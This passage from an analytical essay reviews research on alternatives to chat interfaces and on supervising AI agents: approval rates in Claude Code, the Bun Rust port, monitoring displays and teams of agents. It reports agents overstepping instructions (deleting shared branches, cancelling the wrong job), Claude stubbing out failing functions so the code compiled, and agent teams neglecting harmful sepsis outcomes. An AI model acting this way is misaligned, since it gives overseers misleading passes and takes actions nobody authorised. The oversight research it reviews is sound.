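The CogChat result is better evidence for improving conversations than for replacing them, though Nielsen treats it as evidence against the chat box. CogChat's users still chat, and the system mainly changed the information the model received and the questions users received. Plain chat did worse even though it had the entire conversation in its context.

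Surprise2Refine, by You and colleagues, changes the interface more. It takes two qualities from a designer's collection of sample images, such as composition and art style, and shows a grid of nine pictures that vary along both. The designer can then pick a favourite and ask for small variations, or blend several. In a study of 14 designers, the first sets of pictures were 21 per cent more varied with the grid than with the same image generator without it. The designers rated the tool's support for creativity at 70 out of 100, compared with 56 for the version without the grid. Ten returned to exploring after they had begun refining. No independent judges rated the finished designs, so the study can't show that greater variety led to better work.

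In Zhang and Davis's study of fiction writing, twelve writers set events and characters' states at key points on a timeline, and the AI wrote the prose between them. Experts compared the finished stories with ones written using a chatbot and character sheets. They preferred the characterisation in the timeline stories in 29 of 30 pairs, though they sometimes found the prose overwritten. Of the experiments Nielsen summarises, this one gives the clearest evidence that a different interface can improve the result as well as the user's experience.

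These studies support the third premise for editing and exploring, but they don't show that structure always helps. In another study Nielsen describes, half of the 20 participants preferred chat for answering a single question they already had. Three of the designers who tried the picture grid knew what they wanted from the start and preferred the version without it. Nielsen guesses that structure becomes worthwhile after about five turns of work on one thing with ambiguous vocabulary, but he says nobody has tested this.

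### The argument for specialised tools

Ghosh, Venkit and colleagues (2026) argue in *What if AI systems weren't chatbots?* that a chatbot usually gives one answer and leaves out other views without saying so, whereas a search engine lists several sources. The chatbot then tends to suggest what to do next, which makes users less likely to dispute the answer. As people and employers come to depend on such answers, users may lose skills, and money goes into general chatbots at the expense of specialised tools.

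Ghosh and colleagues propose tools that each do a defined job, with inputs and outputs people can inspect. Users would still frame the problem and interpret the result, as they do with a spreadsheet, where they can read the formula behind each number. The researchers mention AlphaFold, which predicts protein shapes, as an example of an AI system that works without conversation.

A single confident answer hides alternatives, but chat doesn't require a single answer. A developer could have an assistant offer three answers to any question of judgement, as Ghosh and colleagues themselves recommend. Specialised tools can also hide alternatives. The older decision aids gave one recommendation that users couldn't challenge, and people still accepted it too often. A chat user can at least ask for the opposite view, though this is less useful if the assistant changes its answer after any objection.

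Ghosh and colleagues distinguish harms that arise from the model, the interface and the way companies deploy the system. Applied to the complaints in this debate, the distinction gives roughly this:

| Complaint | Main cause | What would help |
|---|---|---|
| The user has to describe which object to change | Chat format | Letting the user point |
| Earlier versions disappear up the page | Chat format | Branches, or versions side by side |
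| The model changes things nobody mentioned | Model | Better models, or software that replaces only the selected part |
| Different companies' models give similar answers | Model | More varied training |
| The assistant gives one answer and doesn't invite doubt | Product design | Several answers, with reasons for and against |
| Data centres use scarce water and raise electricity bills | Investment and deployment | Regulation and fairer pricing |

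Two of the paper's own examples are problems that can arise without chat. When researchers asked models from several companies for a metaphor for time, every model gave one of the same two. Replacing chat with a grid or a slider wouldn't produce a third. The paper blames the ease of chat for the spread of fake sexual images, but it also describes websites that produce them from an uploaded photograph, with no conversation.

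Chat may still contribute indirectly to the harms in the last row, since an interface anyone can use attracts more users and investment. But Ghosh and colleagues accept that specialised tools running on the same concentrated infrastructure would reproduce its harms. Their case for specialised tools is therefore strongest for individual users who need to inspect and control the work, and much weaker as an answer to the economic and environmental problems.

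### What chat does well

The main reply to these criticisms is that people can use a chat box without training. Ghosh and colleagues report that ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude together reached billions of monthly users by late 2025. Few specialised tools could get so many people to try AI, although popularity doesn't show that people get good results.

People can also use chat for tasks that nobody designed a tool for. In one morning, the shop employee may answer a complaint, translate a supplier's email and work out why a spreadsheet total is wrong. Specialised tools would serve her better only if somebody had built all three and she knew where to find them. She can also explain an error in ordinary words, such as "the shop has no tanks until the 14th", which a designer is unlikely to have anticipated with a button.

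Ghosh and colleagues acknowledge that conversation particularly helps language learners and some people with disabilities. A spoken request doesn't require the sight and steady hand needed to drag a cup across a picture. They object to making chat the universal interface, but it could still be one option among several.

Nielsen predicted in 2023 that successful AI interfaces would combine written requests with graphical controls, and products have already moved in that direction. Ghosh and colleagues point to Claude Design, in which users edit a generated design directly, and to Google's NotebookLM, which is organised around documents the user supplies and cites them in its answers. *AI-Instruments* (2025) describes a prototype that turns a request into an object on the screen. One such object shows four pictures, and the user can edit the wording of the request or drag in an example to get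 four more.

A mixed product would show the shop's letter as a document with the chat beside it. The employee could change "Friday" to "the 14th" herself and use the chat to make the whole letter less grovelling. This works only if the software also gives the model her edited version. If the context still contains the old draft, the model may write "Friday" again.

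## From conversation to delegation

When the shop employee edits a letter beside a chat, she sees every change as it happens. An agent can work for hours before it shows her anything, so she uses the conversation to assign the work, interrupt it and review the result. In *Intent by Discovery*, Nielsen compares this role to managing a chauffeur instead of driving. He expects checking the work to become the bottleneck, since producing it now takes people so little effort.

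Most requests still don't run for long. In Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), the median Claude Code turn lasted about 45 seconds, from when it started work until it finished, asked a question or was interrupted by the user. But the longest turns are getting longer. One turn in a thousand ran for roughly 25 minutes or more in October 2025, and for more than 45 minutes by January 2026.

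### What an instruction needs

Nielsen says a usable instruction states the outcome the user wants, the constraints on how the agent may reach it, and the limits of delegation, meaning what the agent may do without asking. Suppose Ana tells an agent to "sort out my trip to the Chicago trade fair".

| Missing part | What can go wrong | What Ana could have added |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome | The agent arranges a flight and a hotel, but Ana mainly wanted appointments with two suppliers | "I need to meet both suppliers while I'm there" |
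| Constraints | It picks the cheapest flight, which lands an hour after her first meeting starts | "Spend at most £1,200, and I can't move Tuesday's 10 o'clock meeting" |
| Limits of delegation | It buys a non-refundable ticket before the shop has approved the trip | "Prepare three options, but don't buy anything" |

Clear limits also reduce the damage from gaps in the other two parts. If the agent chooses a flight that lands too late, Ana loses the fare if it was allowed to buy the ticket, but only a minute of reading and another request if it could only prepare options. Nielsen suggests that a new agent should only draft and prepare at first, and act alone once it has done well at similar work.

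Everyday requests often don't specify exactly what an agent may do. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a user who asked an agent to "clean up old branches" (separate lines of work on the same code). The agent started deleting branches on the shared server, though the user may have meant only the copies on their own computer. Another user said "cancel my job", and the agent chose the job with the most similar name, which could have belonged to someone else. In October 2026, OpenAI also reported that agents had treated routine instructions as broader permission than anyone intended.

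### Approving and interrupting

Nobody can list every limit in advance, so Claude Code originally asked users to approve each command and file change. They accepted 93 per cent of these requests. Most of the actions were probably harmless, but people who approve nearly every request stop reading them. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Willison, 2026) reports a study for Anthropic in which only 13.6 per cent of 1,053 paid testers refused a clearly dangerous command, while an automatic check would have blocked 89 per cent. The testers may have been less careful than people protecting their own files, but the difference is very large.

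Experienced users are less likely to approve each action individually. According to Anthropic, people with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run without any approvals about 20 per cent of the time, and by 750 sessions this had risen to over 40 per cent. Interruptions also rose with experience, from 5 per cent of turns to around 9 per cent. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving every step to stepping in when something goes wrong. That is plausible, but more interruptions don't prove closer supervision, because someone who approves each action can redirect the agent by refusing one and has less need to interrupt.

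The reasons for stopping are more informative. These are the most common ones:

| Why Claude Code stopped | Share | Why people interrupted it | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| To offer a choice of approaches | 35% | To add missing technical context or a correction | 32% |
| To gather test results or other diagnostic information | 21% | It was slow, stuck or doing too much | 17% |
| To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% | They had enough help to continue alone | 7% |
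| To ask for passwords or access | 12% | They wanted to do the next step themselves | 7% |
| To get approval before acting | 11% | To change the requirements | 5% |

About a third of interruptions gave the agent information it needed. Claude Code also asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, and it asked more often than people interrupted. However, Claude itself classified the reasons, and the counts don't show whether it asked when a question was worth the user's time.

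*Large-Scale Study of GitHub Copilot Trajectories* (Nadi, 2026) found that people intervened even less in 7,581 pull requests, or proposed changes to shared code, written by GitHub's Copilot agent. In 58 per cent of them, no one intervened. In the rest, the median was two rounds of exchange, often over small, specific requests, and most of the work was finished before anyone stepped in. But some people may have read the code carefully and not intervened because they found nothing to change.

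### What one person can check

Sumner (2026), in *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, describes a case in which no person could have read everything. At times he had about 64 copies of Claude translating Bun, a program that runs JavaScript, from the programming language Zig into another called Rust. They converted 535,496 lines in 11 days, and the finished change added just over a million. (Sumner works at Anthropic, which owns Bun.)

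A person reading ten lines a minute would need about 1,680 hours, or 210 eight-hour days, to read a million lines. At their fastest, the agents wrote 1,300 lines a minute. Sumner read a good deal of the new code beside the old, but he spent much of his effort on how the agents worked. He first talked with Claude for three hours about how to translate common patterns, had it turn the discussion into a guide, and tried the process on three of the 1,448 files. During the port he read the agents' output for problems, and when he found one, he changed their instructions instead of correcting the code by hand. Before accepting the result, he confirmed that the tests were really running and tried the program himself.

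Bun's existing tests did much of the checking. They make more than a million checks, and because they are written in a third language, they could run unchanged on the new version. Two other copies of Claude also reviewed each piece of code. They saw only the change, not the reasoning behind it, and had instructions to assume it was wrong. These reviews caught, for example, code that would have released the same memory twice.

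Sumner's instructions had gaps too. He asked for all the parts to compile, which means being accepted by the software that turns code into a runnable program. Claude took this to mean that it could replace failing functions with empty ones, which compile but do nothing. In an earlier run, agents sharing a folder had set aside and reset each other's unfinished work until Sumner banned the commands they used to do it. Some tests could exhaust the whole machine and needed "stronger isolation than 'please'", so he had the operating system limit their memory and processor use.

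The port passed every test before Sumner merged it, but it introduced 19 known faults, all since fixed. One arose because a safety check also performed a step that a feature needed. Rust leaves such checks out of the version that users receive, so the feature worked for developers but not for users. In another case, the agents left in a placeholder value that cut the number of file names Bun could store from 8.4 million to about 270,000, a limit that real projects reached. Sumner offered the port as a preview before its official release, which lets people try it on projects the tests don't cover.

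A software port is unusually easy to check because the old program already defines what the new one should do, but there is no test suite for a trip like Ana's. For such tasks, Nielsen recommends that the agent show a preview of its plan before it acts and a receipt afterwards that lists what it changed, what it assumed and what the user can still undo. Ana could then see, without retracing the agent's searches, that it had assumed she would fly on Monday.

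### The cost of review

*AI coding agents are reviewing their own code* (Kerner, 2026) reports a survey of 377 engineers and engineering leaders, 45 per cent of whom named code review as the biggest bottleneck in delivering software. Only 26 per cent were very confident that they understood AI-generated changes as thoroughly as human ones, and 47 per cent said their organisations relied on agents to review code those agents had written. A company that sells AI code review sponsored the survey, so the 45 per cent figure warrants some caution.

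Agents may not be making human reviewers careless, though. Awan (2026), in *Does Working with AI Agents Change How Developers Code, Test, and Review?*, followed 669 developers before and after their projects adopted agents. Their reviews became faster, less detailed and more permissive, but so did the reviews of 228 developers in projects without agents. Testing improved slightly in the projects that adopted agents. Developers in the comparison group may have used AI without leaving a trace, so the study can't rule out a wider effect of AI on reviewing.

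A better display can make supervision more effective. In *Sidekick*, Chang, Xu and colleagues (2026) asked 30 people to answer arithmetic questions while an agent copied scores into a spreadsheet. They had the agent put two wrong scores in each column. Some sessions had only a chat log, and others added a small window with short text summaries. Sidekick's own window also showed a screenshot and a colour that changed from green towards red as failed actions accumulated. When people returned to the spreadsheet, Sidekick replayed what the agent had done, with spoken commentary.

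| | Chat log only | Added text summaries | Sidekick |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors left in the spreadsheet | 2.51 | 2.32 | 1.31 |
| Spreadsheet score | 78.9 | 68.9 | 98.4 |
| Total score, including arithmetic | 148.3 | 138.9 | 162.6 |
| Seconds per look at the agent's work | 12.8 | 10.5 | 8.6 |

Sidekick roughly halved the errors, and people didn't look at the agent's work significantly more often or for longer. Nielsen concludes in an August 2026 summary that it did so without requiring more attention. However, with 30 participants, the study could easily have missed a small increase in attention, and Sidekick's lead over the chat log in total score was not statistically significant (p = 0.079).

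Nielsen, like many participants, also gives much of the credit to the colours. But the colour changed only after more than three failed actions in a row, so two wrong scores in a column shouldn't have triggered it. The replay and the highlighting of recently changed cells probably did more to expose those errors. People still had to supervise with all three displays, and one participant complained that "monitoring becomes an extra task".

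### Five weeks with an agent

Most experiments on working with AI last a single session. Nixon, Choi and colleagues (2026) instead placed an agent in 17 student teams for five weekly sessions, and analysed four of those sessions in *Out of sync*. The agent decided when to join a team's chat. In nine teams it questioned quick agreement, and in the other eight it encouraged quieter members but wasn't allowed to propose solutions.

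The 48 students rated the encouraging agent less helpful than the questioning one in every session, and reflections on it included the phrase "annoying cheerleader". Yet the teams that worked with it rated their own collaboration lower than the other teams did at first and higher by the end. Students' earlier trust in AI didn't predict their opinions of the agent, which depended on how much it contributed that week.

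It isn't clear that the encouraging agent caused the improvement. Teams that found the agent least helpful improved most, so they may have bonded over their shared annoyance with it. The chats lasted about ten minutes each and took place in one university course, so they are limited evidence about teams at work. Still, they suggest that a company shouldn't judge an agent's effect on a team from the first week.

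### Teams of agents

When several agents share a job, each may leave a problem for another to deal with. Psychologists call this diffusion of responsibility when people do it. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared one agent with a team of agents, made up of a manager and eight programmers, on the same task, with all of them running on the same model. The task was to write a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and discharging one cost $500. The program was supposed to catch at least 95 per cent of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 or less.

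No program could do both. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, so the first goal meant treating at least 27 people, at an average cost of

(27 × 4,000 + 73 × 500) / 100 = $1,445.

The budget covered only 14 treatments, so the agents had to choose between saving money and saving lives. The teams' programs missed more cases than the single agents' programs. With Mythos Preview, the strongest of the five Anthropic models in the study, the share of cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for the team's program than for the single agent's.

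Agents in teams tested the complete program less often, noticed fewer of the harmful results, and were less likely to fix those they did notice. These three behaviours statistically accounted for 84 per cent of the gap. They accounted for a smaller share in a second task, which involved a news recommender that had to choose between popular and accurate articles.

Group chat, mutual review, and telling each programmer that it was personally responsible for safety all failed to close the gap reliably. The most dependable remedy was for the manager to write down the safety requirements for the whole system and name one programmer as safety lead, with authority to change anyone's code. In the Bun port, Sumner had that overall responsibility himself.

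Srinivasan and colleagues' agents shared a goal. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) instead studied agents that each serve a different person but draw on the same limited resource, and compared these teams with a single coordinator that served everyone. The figures below are for Claude Opus 5.

| Shared resource and measure | Coordinator | One agent per user | One agent per user, with the best remedy |
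|---|---|---|---|
| Computing budget: share of the best possible value | 64% | 30% | Better than the coordinator with 4 or 8 users, but not with 16 |
| Software release deadline: share of the best possible value | 92% | 81% | 97% |
| Clinic calendar: urgent patient seen in time and displaced patient rebooked | 84% | 71% | 95% |

The agents in the table could message each other, but many did little. With Claude Sonnet 5, the share of agents that ever acted on the computing budget fell from 66 per cent in groups of four to 10 per cent in groups of sixteen.

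In a fourth setting, agents placed group orders and bookings in which one user had a special request. The agent that completed the order had been sent the request in at least 94 per cent of cases but had it in its context in only 47 to 67 per cent, because it often acted before reading its messages. As in human conversation, sending a message wasn't enough to establish common ground. When the software made Opus 5 read its messages first, 73 per cent of previously failed orders met the request, compared with 46 per cent when the researchers reran them unchanged.

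Separate agents can therefore do better than a coordinator, but the remedies differed between settings. For the computing budget, a lead agent ranked the jobs by value. At the clinic, instructing every agent not to postpone urgent patients was enough. Agents from different companies that meet on a shared website may have neither a lead agent nor an agreed rule.

### Whether stronger models are easier to supervise

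A stronger model is probably easier to supervise on a given task. Between August and December 2025, Claude Code's success rate on Anthropic staff's hardest tasks doubled, while human interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session. Stronger models can also review each other's code, as they did for Bun, and block commands that people would have approved.

People tend to give better agents more and harder work. In a hypothetical example, one agent completes 20 tasks a day and gets two wrong, while its successor completes 200 and gets four wrong. The error rate has fallen from 10 to 2 per cent, but the supervisor has twice as many errors to find and must check an average of 50 tasks to find each one, up from ten. People may also intervene less because they have stopped checking. Among developers who build on Anthropic's models, people were involved in 87 per cent of an agent's actions on the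 simplest tasks but only 67 per cent on the most complex.

Srinivasan and colleagues' results leave the question open for teams of agents. On the sepsis task, Mythos Preview had the largest gap between team and single agent, while two weaker models had gaps of about one and five points. On the news recommender, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at three points. A company therefore can't infer how safely a team will behave from its model's strength or from the team's results on a different task.

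Much depends on whether checking the work becomes easier as doing it does. Sumner could run a million checks on each new version of Bun, and Ana can compare three flights in a minute. A long research report is harder to check because someone has to read it closely to find the mistakes, and a stronger model can produce more reports than anyone has time to read.
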